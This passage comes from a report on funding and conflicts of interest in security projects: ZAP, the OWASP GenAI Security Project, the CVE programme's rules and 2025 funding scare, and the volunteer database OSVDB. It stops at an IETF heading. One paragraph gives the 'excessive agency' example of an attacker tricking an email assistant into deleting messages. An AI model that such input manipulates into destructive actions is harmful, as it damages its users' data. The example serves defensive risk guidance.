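The Checkmarx deal clearly rescued ZAP, or at least completed a rescue that Crash Override had begun. Bennetts called it by far the largest investment any company had made in ZAP, and said the project might not have survived until then without Crash Override. The case that Checkmarx has captured the project is much weaker. ZAP tests web applications and does not rate Checkmarx's products, so Checkmarx has no rating to influence. It could still steer development towards features its paid product needs, or leave gaps in the free tool that customers must pay to fill. No known change to ZAP fits either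 description. But according to ZAP, three members of the core team now work for Checkmarx, and the project would be in serious trouble if the company lost interest.

The open licence limits what Checkmarx can do, because competitors may also build products on ZAP and nobody can withdraw the code already published. Critics of Checkmarx's stewardship could copy the program in minutes, but Bennetts estimates that a fork would need at least two full-time developers, so they would face the same shortage of money that drove ZAP out of OWASP.

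### Sponsors of the GenAI Security Project

Another OWASP project, the GenAI Security Project, has attracted sponsors without leaving OWASP. It grew out of a 2023 list of the ten main risks in applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One risk is excessive agency, where a developer gives a model more tools or permissions than it needs. For example, if an email assistant that only has to summarise messages can also delete them, an attacker could trick it into doing so. The list's 2026 edition had more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, according to OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026).

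The project began to seek sponsors in November 2024 because the foundation could give it only limited resources. OWASP (2024) named 11 initial sponsors, including the security vendors Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and Lakera. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Sponsorship Comittment*, a gold sponsor pays between $22,500 and $35,000 a year, depending on its size, and a silver sponsor pays between $7,500 and $15,000. A large gold sponsor's annual fee is more than six times what all OWASP projects together received in January 2023.

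In return, sponsors mainly get publicity. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Become A Sponsor* offers them their logo on the website and in every project document, a page of their own, joint webinars and discounts on event sponsorship. The benefits do not include a vote, and the project promises that sponsorship does not affect governance. OWASP issues the invoices, so the money still goes through the foundation.

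Even so, the project takes an interest in how its sponsors fare. In March 2026, OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) listed five former sponsors that larger companies had bought, including Lakera, bought by Check Point, and presented the acquisitions as evidence of its role in shaping the market. A year earlier, OWASP was considering the project for flagship status. In *Flagship status for two AI projects*, an email thread started by Springett (2025), project co-lead Scott Clinton offered the reviewers an update that began with five new sponsors.

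Several of the project's leaders also have ties to companies in the field. Clinton, now its chair, holds board and advisory roles with technology companies, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Scott Clinton* page. Steve Wilson, who founded the list and sits on the project's board, is chief AI and product officer at the security vendor Exabeam. The project's *Core Team Member* page lists people from the security companies Zenity and Cybeats, but also from SAP, Salesforce and the health insurer UnitedHealth Group.

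The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Project Governance* allows anyone to contribute or propose a change, but gives binding votes only to board members, the core team and initiative leaders. The board and core team elect new board members, so the project's more than 30,000 followers have no say in who runs it. The board also approves budgets and makes the final decision on disputes, so the people responsible for the money can also settle arguments about content.

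Sponsors cannot buy votes in the project, although their employees can earn them by doing enough of the work. The project's governance rules do not limit how many voters may share an employer. They also contain no recusal requirement of their own, though conflicted leaders still have a general duty to step aside under OWASP's *Conflict of Interest* (2024). The project also has a rule that every proposal for a new initiative should include a version that costs nothing. This protects the work from dependence on sponsors, because volunteers can in principle go ahead if nobody pays.

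As a further safeguard, the 2026 list's authors compared the experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency came third. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, said that expert opinion and the incident record agreed most clearly on this category, and that this showed companies where to start. Zenity backs the project and has an employee on the core team, so his enthusiasm recalls the 2017 dispute over A7. Unlike A7, this category has incident data as well as expert judgement to support it, though the value of that check depends on who supplied the incidents and how the authors chose them.

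Keeping money separate from content matters most where the project helps buyers choose between vendors. The project publishes a directory of AI security products and criteria for choosing a supplier of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Fujitsu, which became a sponsor in March 2026, said it contributed to OWASP's guidelines and drew on the project's work to develop its own scanners for AI systems. There is no evidence that Fujitsu shaped the buying criteria, but a company in its position would benefit if they matched its product. A recusal rule for such cases would be better protection than a promise of neutrality.

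Another OWASP project, the AI Exchange, separates sponsorship from influence over the text less clearly. It lists helping to develop AI security guidelines as a benefit of sponsorship. Anyone may contribute to an OWASP project for free, so sponsors may gain nothing extra, but the offer makes influence appear to be for sale.

The foundation itself takes a lot of money from companies, but spreads it across many of them. OWASP's *Board Summary* (2025) shows a target of $600,000 from corporate supporters for 2025. The 2024 conference in San Francisco brought in about $1.2 million from 64 exhibitors and 10 sponsors, an average of roughly $16,000 each, so the foundation could afford to lose any one of them. It has also asked security specialists at airlines, financial firms and video game developers what would persuade their companies to contribute. These companies use OWASP's guidance but don't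 sell security products, so they would have less to gain from biasing it.

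## CVE: one government payer, and vendors that number their own flaws

OWASP could lose any one of its exhibitors and carry on, but the US government has been the CVE programme's sole funder from the start, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. Vendors contribute work instead of money. Many of them decide which flaws in their own products get a CVE number, and then write the public description. A vendor might therefore keep an embarrassing flaw off the list. The government has no product to protect, but it might stop paying for the list.

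### How a flaw gets its number

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs the CVE programme day to day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, pays it to do so. A volunteer CVE Board approves the rules. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers, each within an agreed scope. Radical Notion's *CNA vs Root vs ADP* gives Microsoft, Google and Red Hat as examples, but open source projects, researchers, national response teams and bug bounty companies can also be CNAs.

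Suppose a researcher finds a way to read other people's messages in a company's chat program and reports it privately to the company. If the company is a CNA, its security team decides whether she has found a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the team agrees that she has found one, it reserves an ID made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, and gives it to her. Both sides then usually keep quiet while the company prepares a fix. After publishing its warning, the company has 72 hours to add a record to the public CVE list.

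A CVE record must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw and its type or cause, and link to at least one other public source. The description may not contain advertising or credits for a person, company or tool, so a security vendor can't use it to promote the scanner that found the flaw. Credits can go in a separate field.

Other organisations then add details to the record, such as a severity score and standard product names, in a process called enrichment. The product names let a company's software identify which of its machines have the flaw. The US standards agency NIST runs the best-known source of enrichment, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and CISA runs a similar project called Vulnrichment.

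Many vendors are not CNAs. Someone who finds a flaw in their products can request a CVE ID from a CNA of last resort, which is MITRE for much of the programme. MITRE prefers the vendor to make the request, but will accept one from the finder if the vendor is unwilling or unreachable.

### When the vendor says no

The rules give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, the first chance to number a flaw. This makes sense because the vendor knows the product best, and having one organisation to contact first makes it less likely that two will number the same flaw. Each CNA writes its own scope, which must be approved by MITRE and by the CNA's Root, an organisation that trains and supervises a group of CNAs. A vendor may leave some of its products out of its scope, but it can't veto the numbering of their flaws, because another CNA with a suitable scope can number them.

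Other CNAs should accept a vendor's statement that its product has a vulnerability. But if the vendor says there is no vulnerability, or refuses to assign a number, the finder has other options, which depend mainly on whether the flaw is already public.

| Situation | What happens next | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is public, and the vendor declines or doesn't answer | The Root decides whether the flaw is real and, if it is, must get another CNA to number it | 72 hours for the vendor, then up to 72 hours for the Root |
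| The flaw is private, and the vendor admits it but won't number it | The finder can ask a CNA of last resort for a number, or assign one if the finder is a CNA with a suitable scope | No fixed limit |
| The flaw is private, and the vendor denies that it exists | The finder must open a dispute, which the vendor hears first | About eight working days at each level |

A vendor has the most power in the last case. Under the CVE Program's dispute policy (2022), a complaint goes first to the CNA whose decision the finder is contesting. The CNA has three working days to acknowledge the complaint and another five to decide, and it may ask for more time. The finder can then appeal to the Root, to a top-level Root (MITRE or CISA), and finally to a Council of Roots, which chooses whether to hear the case. Each level has the same deadlines, so a dispute that goes through all four can take more than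 six weeks, even without extensions.

A finder who loses patience can publish the flaw, and the 72-hour limits then apply. But publication also informs attackers, possibly before a fix exists, so a responsible finder will hesitate. The risk of publication still gives the vendor a reason to take a private report seriously.

Some finders can't publish their findings because they have agreed not to. A vendor might accept reports only through a programme that pays for them but forbids finders to discuss them. Under a rule that took effect in August 2026, each CNA must offer a way to request a number without conditions that restrict assigning it or publishing the record. A CNA that fails to do so loses its right of first refusal, and the finder can go to another CNA.

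None of these checks helps when the vendor's own engineers find the flaw. The rules recommend, but do not require, that a CNA disclose and number a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires customers to act. A vendor can therefore quietly fix such a flaw in a routine update without breaking a mandatory rule, and there is no outside finder to complain. Under-reporting is probably most common among flaws that vendors find themselves, and outsiders are least able to measure it there.

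The penalties are fairly mild. A Root must review serious or repeated breaches, and the Board may then withdraw an organisation's CNA status. A vendor that lost this status would no longer have the first say over numbering its own flaws, but someone else could still number them.

### curl and the problem of too many numbers

Vendors have an obvious reason to number too few flaws, while finders have a reason to want too many, since a CVE number is public proof of a discovery. An unfounded record can send thousands of administrators looking for a fix they don't need, and the software's maintainers have to answer their questions.

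Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and many other products include it. The project became a CNA partly to keep outsiders from assigning bogus numbers to its code. In *Inside a CVE dispute*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a case in which the team decided that an issue did not deserve a number and an outside party disagreed. The team saw this as the kind of judgement that CNA status exists to let it make, though to the outsider it could look like a developer hiding a flaw.

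Curl is free, so a refusal protects no sales, though it may protect the project's reputation and its volunteers' time. A company that refused on the same technical grounds would look more suspect. The dispute procedure treats both cases alike, which seems right, because it relies on evidence and written reasons from both sides rather than a judgment of their motives.

The rules favour listing when the evidence is unclear. A CNA that can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign a number so that people can discuss the issue. A CNA of last resort may also publish a record based on a finder's claim. If the vendor then argues that the product works as intended, and neither side can prove its case, the record can stay on the list with a "disputed" tag. But if the vendor is also a CNA, the CNA of last resort must consult it before publishing.

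Independent databases can also press a reluctant vendor. According to VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority*, the database, itself a CNA, responds to a finder's request by first asking the vendor's CNA to accept, reject or dispute the report. If the vendor accepts, VulDB hands over the whole case. The vendor still gets the first chance to handle the report, but VulDB now knows about the flaw too and has asked for an answer.

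The rules also bar a CNA from refusing to assign a number solely because of the type of technology, and they specifically name AI and cloud services. CVE therefore covers ordinary security flaws in AI products, but not everything a register of AI flaws might need.

### Vendors on the Board and among the Roots

Vendors also help make the rules and hear appeals. Red Hat, which sells open source software to businesses, is a CNA for its own products, a Root for other CNAs and a CNA of last resort. Its guide for the last role says that Roots share responsibility for handling disputes. Neither the CNA rules nor the dispute policy tells a Root with a commercial interest in a case to step aside, although the losing side can appeal to the level above.

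The minutes of the CVE Board (2026) for 21 January list 23 members, including those who were absent. Eight appear with companies that sell software or hardware, including Microsoft, Cisco, Broadcom and CrowdStrike, and another seven appear with no employer. Tod Beardsley appears as a member of Austin Hackers Anonymous, a group he helped to found, but he is also a vice president at the security vendor runZero. He describes both roles openly in his runZero articles, but readers can't tell from the minutes alone how many members work for vendors.

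Beardsley himself calls the Board "pretty heavy with U.S.-based software vendors". At the January meeting, members worried about how it would look to interview a candidate with ties to an organisation that already had a seat. The nominator said the choice was based on personal merit, not the employer, and the Board voted unanimously to go ahead. At the same meeting, the Board had to work out how to handle a code of conduct complaint when some members had a conflict of interest, because it was still writing the protocol for such cases. Members agreed that anyone with a conflict should take no part in the review or the decision, and that a small group without conflicts should handle both.

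These safeguards are weak for a body with so many vendor employees, but the rules the Board has approved don't suggest that vendors have captured it. The August 2026 revision took away a vendor's right of first refusal if it attached restrictive conditions to reports, and an earlier revision made clear that a vendor may not leave a product's flaws unnumbered just because the product is old. Both changes made the rules stricter for vendors, as do the 72-hour limits.

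The Board has less control over MITRE, which runs the programme. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) describes the Board as largely advisory, with MITRE making the final operational decisions. Beardsley complained in mid-2026 that he was "desperate for some actual board authority" to make MITRE update the programme's website and demand better data.

### April 2025: a day's notice

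On 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum told the Board in a memo that MITRE's contract to run CVE would expire the next day. He warned that a break in service could harm national vulnerability databases, security tools, the teams that respond to attacks and "all manner of critical infrastructure", as quoted by Virginia Business. The memo leaked almost immediately, Beardsley recalled in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025).

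CISA used an option to extend the contract that night, hours before it lapsed. The agency called CVE "invaluable" but did not immediately tell CyberScoop how long the extension would last. It was for 11 months, to March 2026. Socket (2025), a security company, pointed out that this left the programme's long-term governance unresolved.

There is no evidence that a vendor had anything to do with the scare. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA expected large cuts and had already ended some contracts and let others run out. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had promised a broad review of the agency's spending. For several years, Republicans had accused CISA of helping to censor conservative opinions online. That dispute had nothing to do with software flaws, but the CVE list depended on CISA's budget.

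CVE also seems to have had a weak claim on that budget. Pete Allor, a Board member, later told CSO Online that the programme used to compete with other projects for whatever money was left over. Most Board members probably knew little about this. At the end of May 2025, six weeks after the scare, the CVE Board (2025) was still compiling questions about funding to send to its sponsor.

### The CVE Foundation and CISA's objection to privatisation

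Within a day of MITRE's warning, some Board members announced a new non-profit, the CVE Foundation. It was ready to take over collecting and cataloguing flaws, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025). The foundation, which Allor co-founded, wanted to make CVE less reliant on one government.

CISA responded in September 2025 with a plan for what it called the programme's "Quality Era". The programme had spent years recruiting more CNAs, and CISA now wanted more complete, accurate and timely records. It also wanted to keep control of CVE, which it said should remain publicly maintained and vendor-neutral. It argued that private organisations have conflicts of interest even when they mean well, because they put shareholder value ahead of national security, and that CISA was accountable to the American people.

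The argument works well against selling CVE to a company. A vulnerability intelligence firm that owned the list could, for example, delay free records to help sell its paid service. The argument is much less convincing against the CVE Foundation, a non-profit with no shareholders. The foundation's weak point would be its donors. If most of its money came from large software companies, it would have to stay independent of funders whose flaws it listed. CISA also had its own interest, since it was arguing to keep its role five months after nearly letting the contract lapse.

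CISA conceded part of the foundation's case. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reports that the agency was considering ways to diversify CVE's funding. The technology industry also wanted change, though only modest change. In *Strengthening the CVE Program*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, called for stable and transparent funding and offered to work with CISA on improvements.

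It is unclear how much money the CVE Foundation could raise. A commentator for Energy Central believes that organisations and governments around the world have promised enough to pay for a sizeable increase in MITRE's contract, but he names no sum or donor.

### A contract the Board can't see

The extension was due to expire in March 2026. At the January meeting, Board members heard that there would be no "funding cliff" in March and that operations would continue well beyond then. CSO Online reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, CVE had moved from the optional part of CISA's budget to a protected line. Allor called that "a huge change". CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the programme was fully funded.

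The contract's terms are secret, even from the Board. One member has repeatedly asked to see the contract, and MITRE has refused each time, citing legal protections. A request under the US Freedom of Information Act had also gone unanswered.

The Board can't tell how long the money will last, what MITRE has promised to deliver or how CISA will judge the results. Some secrecy about a government contract is normal, since a contractor may not want competitors to know its prices, but Allor argued that a programme that claims to serve the public should at least disclose how it measures success. The secrecy also makes it hard to verify that the budget line is protected, because that claim is based on unnamed sources and Allor's understanding of what changed.

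The new arrangement removed the threat of a shutdown, and the CVE Foundation began to reconsider its plans. Allor compared the programme to a horse he didn't need to wrestle down if he could use it "bridled". That was a sensible response to a problem that seemed to have gone away, but the main plan for a second source of money lost urgency while the programme still had only one.

### A proposal to put CVE into law

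In June 2026, US Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides proposed settling the CVE programme's status by law through an amendment to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Beardsley reviewed the text for runZero and found both advantages and risks.

The amendment would make CISA the programme's operating authority; today it is formally only the sponsor. It would also replace the Board with one of at most 15 members. By Beardsley's count, the old Board had 21 full members and three liaisons. Up to seven seats would be permanent, for the heads of CISA and NIST or their delegates, and for the top-level Roots. The rest would rotate among people such as foreign officials, academics, independent researchers and software experts. At least five of the first rotating members would have to come from the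 old Board.

Under this plan, vendors would probably lose influence to CISA. Its director would appoint every rotating member after considering recommendations from Congress, industry and others, whereas CISA has no power to appoint members today. The director could remove a member only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty or misconduct, which would help protect members who criticise the agency. Beardsley thinks CISA already has outsized influence because it pays for everything and holds three of the 24 seats.

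The amendment would let CISA keep the money Congress gives it for CVE until the agency spends it, instead of losing the remainder at the end of the year. That would prevent one kind of sudden lapse, but Congress would still have to vote for the money. The amendment would also allow voluntary contributions from abroad, which could give CVE more than one payer for the first time.

The House rejected the rules for debating the defence bill on 30 June, so it did not vote on the amendment then. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA officials warned in August that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt. Board members had expressed similar unease in January about an earlier piece of draft legislation. As far as they knew, nobody had consulted the programme about it.

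### European alternatives and the cost of a second number

The 2025 scare encouraged other organisations to prepare to work without CVE. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, reserved blocks of CVE numbers so it could keep assigning them if the system faltered. The Stack reported during the scare that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre had launched GCVE, a decentralised numbering scheme. Under such a scheme, several organisations can issue numbers without waiting for a central body, so the end of a single contract cannot stop them all.

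The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has launched its own system too. The EU database builds on CVE numbers, and ENISA takes part in the CVE programme and says it remains committed to it, which limits the challenge to CVE. But CSO Online's source said some Europeans did not want their technical data to depend directly on something the US government funds. There were reportedly discussions about changing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, to refer to an ENISA number instead of a CVE one.

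Volunteers ran an independent list called OSVDB until they closed it after companies used its data. CVE is useful mainly because everybody uses the same numbers, and any second list weakens that advantage. If a school administrator gets a warning with a European number and a fix with an American one, she has to find out whether they concern the same flaw. If she guesses wrong, she may install the fix twice or not at all. Security tools can keep tables that match one set of numbers to the other, but somebody has to maintain them, and two bodies may disagree on whether a bug counts as one flaw or three.

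The CNA rules show how much work it takes to avoid this even within one system. Products that share the same faulty code share one number, while products with similar faults in separate code should each get their own. CNAs should also ask finders whether they have already requested a number elsewhere. Beardsley fears that closer US government control could drive other countries to build their own systems and undo 25 years of work towards a common one. But he also notes that foreign scientists cooperate happily with NASA, so government ownership needn't have that effect.

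Besides acting as a spare, a second list would reduce the power of a vendor that declined to number a flaw, because a separate organisation could list it anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes that other countries help fund and run one global catalogue, with more open and inclusive governance than CVE has now. This would bring some of the benefits of a second list without splitting the numbers. It would also address the dependence on a single payer, but governments would have to agree on who was in charge and keep paying.

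### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

By mid-September 2026, the programme had published more than 67,000 CVE records that year and was forecast to reach 96,000 by the end of December (O'Flaherty, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, 2026). Two months later, the French technology site Clubic put the total at over 100,000 (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). If both sources counted the same way, the monthly rate roughly doubled in the autumn and the total passed the forecast about six weeks early. VulnCheck attributes most of the year's increase to AI, which makes flaws much quicker to find.

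Attackers still use only a small share of vulnerabilities, about 1,400 out of 100,000 (1.4%) by VulnCheck's estimate. That supports examining the dangerous ones first, and NIST has accepted this reasoning. It will stop enriching most CVE records and concentrate on those that present the greatest risk, Socket reports. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) was already struggling before the surge. During the CVE funding scare of April 2025, The Stack wrote that the NVD was arguably in a worse crisis than CVE. In August 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the database, including how it should assess risk (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*).

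Triage is a reasonable response to a shortage of staff, but it may unintentionally increase vendors' influence. The programme encourages CNAs to enrich their own records, and Beardsley says the results vary. When NIST also scored a flaw, customers could compare its score with the vendor's. Without NIST's score, the vendor's may be the only one they can easily find, and a vendor has some reason to understate how serious its flaws are. CISA's Vulnrichment can provide a second assessment for some records, but the same government funds it.

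CISA published a longer plan for better records in September 2026, covering governance, participation, data systems and the content of the records. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reported that experts were sceptical and objected that the plan did not deal with software identifiers, the standard names that let a computer match a record to the right product. CISA had also not released its baseline figures on the quality of existing records, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the plan has worked. A month later, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped to oversee the agency's work on software flaws, announced that she was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

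## OSVDB: a volunteer database closed after companies used its data

The Open Source Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) was an earlier attempt to list software flaws without relying on a vendor or, as CVE did, on a government. Volunteers opened it to the public in 2004 and closed it in April 2016. The maintainers blamed companies that had built products on the data and contributed nothing in return. One of the founders held the maintainers responsible, because they had gradually restricted access to the data while a business started by one of them sold it.

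Much of the story comes from Brian Martin, the database's main editor, who blogs as Jericho. His fullest account is *OSVDB, FIN, and Lessons Learned* (Jericho, 2020), a draft he eventually posted half-finished. Martin went on to work on the commercial database that continued after OSVDB closed, and he acknowledged in *Rebuttal* (Jericho, 2016) that his ties to both databases gave him some bias.

### A list that no vendor owned

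A group of security researchers came up with the idea for OSVDB after the antivirus company Symantec bought SecurityFocus, which owned the flaw database Bugtraq. H.D. Moore, one of the group, recalled in Network World's *Open-source vulnerabilities database shuts down* that they worried about what would happen to Bugtraq under its new owner. Moore announced OSVDB at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2002, but the group argued about who should fund it and how to build it, and soon lost momentum. Jake Kouns and Chris Sullo took over about a year later and recruited Martin. They opened the database on 31 March 2004 and set up a non-profit, the Open Security Foundation, to run it. Kouns (2008) listed protection from commercial acquisition among the foundation's purposes.

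A moderator gave each newly reported flaw a number, a title and some links. Volunteers then searched for the details and filled in a description, the affected products and any known solution. They called this "mangling". A moderator checked their work before it went public.

The team also read changelogs, the lists of what a developer has changed in each version of a program, to find flaws that vendors had fixed without much publicity. In *Vulnerability Counts and OSVDB Advocacy* (Jericho, 2008), Martin reported that OSVDB had 27 entries for a program called Beehive Forum, while none of the rival databases he checked had more than eight. Such searches would still be useful today because CVE's rules allow quiet fixes.

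According to Martin, OSVDB had passed 100,000 entries by November 2013, over 20,000 more than CVE. A forum post by Compu KTed (2014), *(OSVDB) Open Sourced Vulnerability Database*, listed the site's own total as 102,852 in March 2014.

### Three people and a thousand flaws a month

The project's leaders had hoped that a thousand or more professionals would each give 15 minutes a week. A thousand would have equaled about six full-time workers. Instead, Martin recalls, he and a volunteer known as Lyger did over 95% of the work in the early years. They could keep up with CVE and add flaws it lacked, but could not complete the entries to their own standard.

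OSVDB's *Challenge* (2010), a fundraising appeal, reported that the project was adding about 1,000 flaws a month to the database and that three people published most of them. The project hoped to raise $9,000 in three months. One of the three, who wrote the appeal, promised 50 cents of their own money for every new entry, up to $2,500. A month later Kouns, the foundation's chairman, wrote that relying on volunteers was "proving to be an unsustainable model" (jkouns, 2010, *Open Security Foundation*).

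Martin probably exaggerates how little everyone else did. In the 2020 draft he puts the outside volunteers' share of the data at 0.001% in one place and below 0.01% in another, which would be one entry or fewer than ten in a database of 100,000. Yet in *We're Still Here* (Jericho, 2012) he mentioned a couple of dozen casual volunteers, who mostly edited entries on flaws they had found themselves or added CVE numbers. Moore also remembers several heavy contributors from outside the core team. But Kouns and the appeal both support Martin's main point, that a handful of people did most of the work.

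### A licence that companies ignored

OSVDB began under an open source licence. Martin says the maintainers changed the licence soon after they launched a new version of the site in December 2007, because they had received almost no outside help for three years. They also renamed the project the Open *Sourced* Vulnerability Database, to indicate that the information came from open sources. Individuals could still use the data for free, even at work, but a company that built it into a product had to buy a licence. The maintainers did not always make this clear, and in June 2008 Kouns was still describing the contents as free of restrictions on use.

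OSVDB's final licence required companies to have an agreement even to use the data in a free marketing report, and universities and non-profits needed permission for similar work. The licence banned scraping (using a program to copy a website page by page), and nobody could redistribute the database without permission. It also made volunteers' contributions the foundation's property.

The maintainers could do little to enforce any of this. When they caught a company breaking the licence, they asked it to contribute, pay or stop. Martin says one company that was clearly making considerable money from the data offered them $20. In 2012 he wrote that they had spent most of the previous year on such conversations. Companies complained when a server upgrade broke the bulk download, but he said he was in no hurry to fix it because none of them wanted to buy a licence. He credited two companies,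 Tenable Network Security and Layered Technologies, with years of support.

OSVDB's editors also used other databases. In 2008 Martin said it was accepted practice for databases to monitor each other, and that OSVDB closely monitored CVE and Secunia, a commercial rival. This makes his complaints about copying less convincing, though using a rival's list for leads takes more work than copying finished entries into a product.

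In April 2014 he accused SecurityFocus, whose sale had prompted OSVDB's founding, of using OSVDB heavily until the maintainers blocked scraping, then switching to Secunia. His evidence, in *Secunia has now put ALL vulnerability info behind login* (security curmudgeon, 2014), was mostly timing. On the day he wrote, SecurityFocus had published three advisories on older flaws, each less than 12 hours after Secunia's advisory on the same flaw. This suggests that SecurityFocus was using Secunia's data, but it doesn't show that it had used OSVDB's.

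A week later, OSVDB publicly accused the antivirus company McAfee of scraping. It counted 2,219 requests from McAfee between 4 and 6 May. If each request fetched a different entry, McAfee copied about 2% of the database. McAfee responded, and the security firm Errata Security defended it in *No, McAfee didn't violate ethics scraping OSVDB* (2014). Errata Security argued that anyone may read what a website makes public, whatever its licence says, and that only republishing the data without permission could be wrong. It thought an engineer had probably been trying out the data, and that McAfee would have paid for anything it put in a product.

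The number of requests cannot show what McAfee meant to do with the data. But McAfee could have tried out the data without breaking the licence, because OSVDB's maintainers were willing to arrange a trial. They told McAfee to ask Risk Based Security, the company that was selling the data by then.

### Risk Based Security and the end of the public site

According to Moore, Kouns had started Risk Based Security, which had an exclusive licence to OSVDB's content. The company became the foundation's partner in February 2011. It hired people to enter new flaws, sold the results as a commercial database called VulnDB, and passed much of the data back to the public site. In 2014 Martin said the public entries lacked only some dates, technical notes and testing notes, and were still at least 80% open. Moore recalls that the maintainers first put bulk downloads behind a login, then turned them off,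 and made visitors prove they were human.

The free site made VulnDB harder to sell. Martin writes that potential customers asked why they should pay for it when they could scrape OSVDB, and that telling them they would still need a licence seldom changed their minds.

In April 2015 Black Duck Software, which helps companies manage open source code, announced a product that used Risk Based Security's data. In late May, Risk Based Security moved to a new data-entry system, and updates to the public site stopped. Martin says no one complained for months. He does not explain why the new system could not supply the public site as the old one had.

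The site then developed software and hardware faults, and the foundation had no developers to fix them. The foundation had reported total revenue of only $6,000 for 2014. On 5 April 2016 Martin announced the closure, and the maintainers took the database down immediately (Softpedia, 2016). Martin declined outside help in the announcement, which SecurityWeek quoted: "We are not looking for anyone to offer assistance at this point."

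Some people offered money anyway, and others asked for a copy to keep the database online. Martin replied that the project had needed this support for ten years, and that companies would keep breaking the licence. Moore pointed out that dozens of security products now contained references to a dead website, and that many flaws had no number except OSVDB's.

VulnDB continued and reached its 300,000th entry in November 2022, according to Flashpoint's *The Journey to 300,000 Vulnerabilities* (2022). By then, the security company Flashpoint had made VulnDB one of its products, and Martin became its "Vulnerability Historian".

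### Exhausted volunteers or a sponsor's takeover?

The timing supports Martin's explanation of why OSVDB needed a sponsor, since Kouns called the volunteer model unsustainable a year before the partnership with Risk Based Security. Commercial copying was only part of the problem. Without it, three people would still have had a thousand flaws a month to publish. But because of the copying, they also lost time, goodwill and licence fees that might have paid for help.

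They would have needed a lot of help. Martin put the cost of CVE and a related project at over $1.5 million a year, more than three times what Risk Based Security was spending. That suggests the company spent around $500,000 a year. In 2010, the volunteers had been trying to raise $9,000.

The sponsor's business better explains why the public version ended. From 2011 the company's employees did most of the data entry, so the public site depended on the company's willingness to share. By 2015 the site was competing with the company's product. The database survived, but without public access. Martin comes close to accepting the business explanation when he writes that the new model was a sustainable way to keep the database going.

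Moore, the main source for the opposing account, wasn't neutral either. He had left the project early, and his hacking tool, Metasploit, relied on OSVDB's numbers. He thinks the trouble began long before the sponsor arrived. He says it was clear by about 2005 that the database would not stay open, and that Kouns was threatening to close it about once a year. If so, the maintainers may have discouraged some of the volunteers they needed. Martin insists that the lack of help came first, and nobody has published figures that would settle the question.

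Kouns chaired the foundation and, by Moore's account, founded the company that received the licence. That is a serious conflict of interest, even if licensing the database was the only way to keep it alive. Martin does not explain who approved the deal for the foundation, whether Kouns stepped aside, or what the foundation was to receive in return.

The OSVDB case is not evidence of vendor capture. Risk Based Security sold information about flaws, not the flawed products, and there is no known case of the maintainers softening or removing an entry to please a vendor. The maintainers did have some ties to vendors. High-Tech Bridge (2012), a security company in Geneva, announced that Kouns and Martin were joining its advisory board as it became a partner of OSVDB. The public lost access to the data, but the entries seem to have stayed unbiased despite these ties.

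### Licences, paid work and succession

In the four years after OSVDB changed its licence, Martin says, no companies came forward to buy a licence. When the project closed, the licence also prevented anyone from legally putting a copy of the database online. An open licence would have allowed a fork, though it would not have stopped the scraping. The fork's maintainers would still have needed money for staff, as ZAP's did, but they would have started with 100,000 entries.

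Charging companies also takes staff time that a small project may not have. WPScan is a free security scanner whose author offered a paid licence to companies that broke the terms of the free one. They all refused, and most stopped using the program. He sometimes spent a whole day arguing with them by email. Restricting access can also make a database less useful to others. MITRE (2015) told the CVE Board that CVE would stop citing Secunia and another database, X-Force, because both had limited access to their information.

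Paying people to maintain the database did work. Risk Based Security's employees kept it up to date, and the public benefited for four years, but no known term of the deal required the company to keep sharing the data. The foundation could have asked the company to release every entry in full after, say, six months, which would have let it sell early access while the public kept a complete archive. Early access does seem to have commercial value, since Flashpoint's *VulnDB Uncovers 100,000+ Hidden Vulnerabilities Beyond CVE* advertises information that arrives two weeks sooner than CVE's on average.

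The foundation could also have left a full copy of the database with a university or another non-profit, with permission to publish it if updates stopped for six months. Updates stopped more than ten months before the site closed, so the other organisation could have published its copy before the original disappeared. The foundation would have needed directors with no stake in Risk Based Security to insist on such terms.

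## The IETF: individual participation and the dispute over TLS 1.3

Unlike OSVDB, which by the end depended on one company's employees, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) depends on the employees of many companies, including competitors, but its rules treat each of them as an individual. The IETF writes standards for exchanging data over the internet, including TLS, which encrypts web traffic. Its working groups discuss drafts on public mailing lists and at meetings, and the finished documents appear in a numbered series called RFCs (Requests for Comments).

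### Individuals, rough consensus and patents

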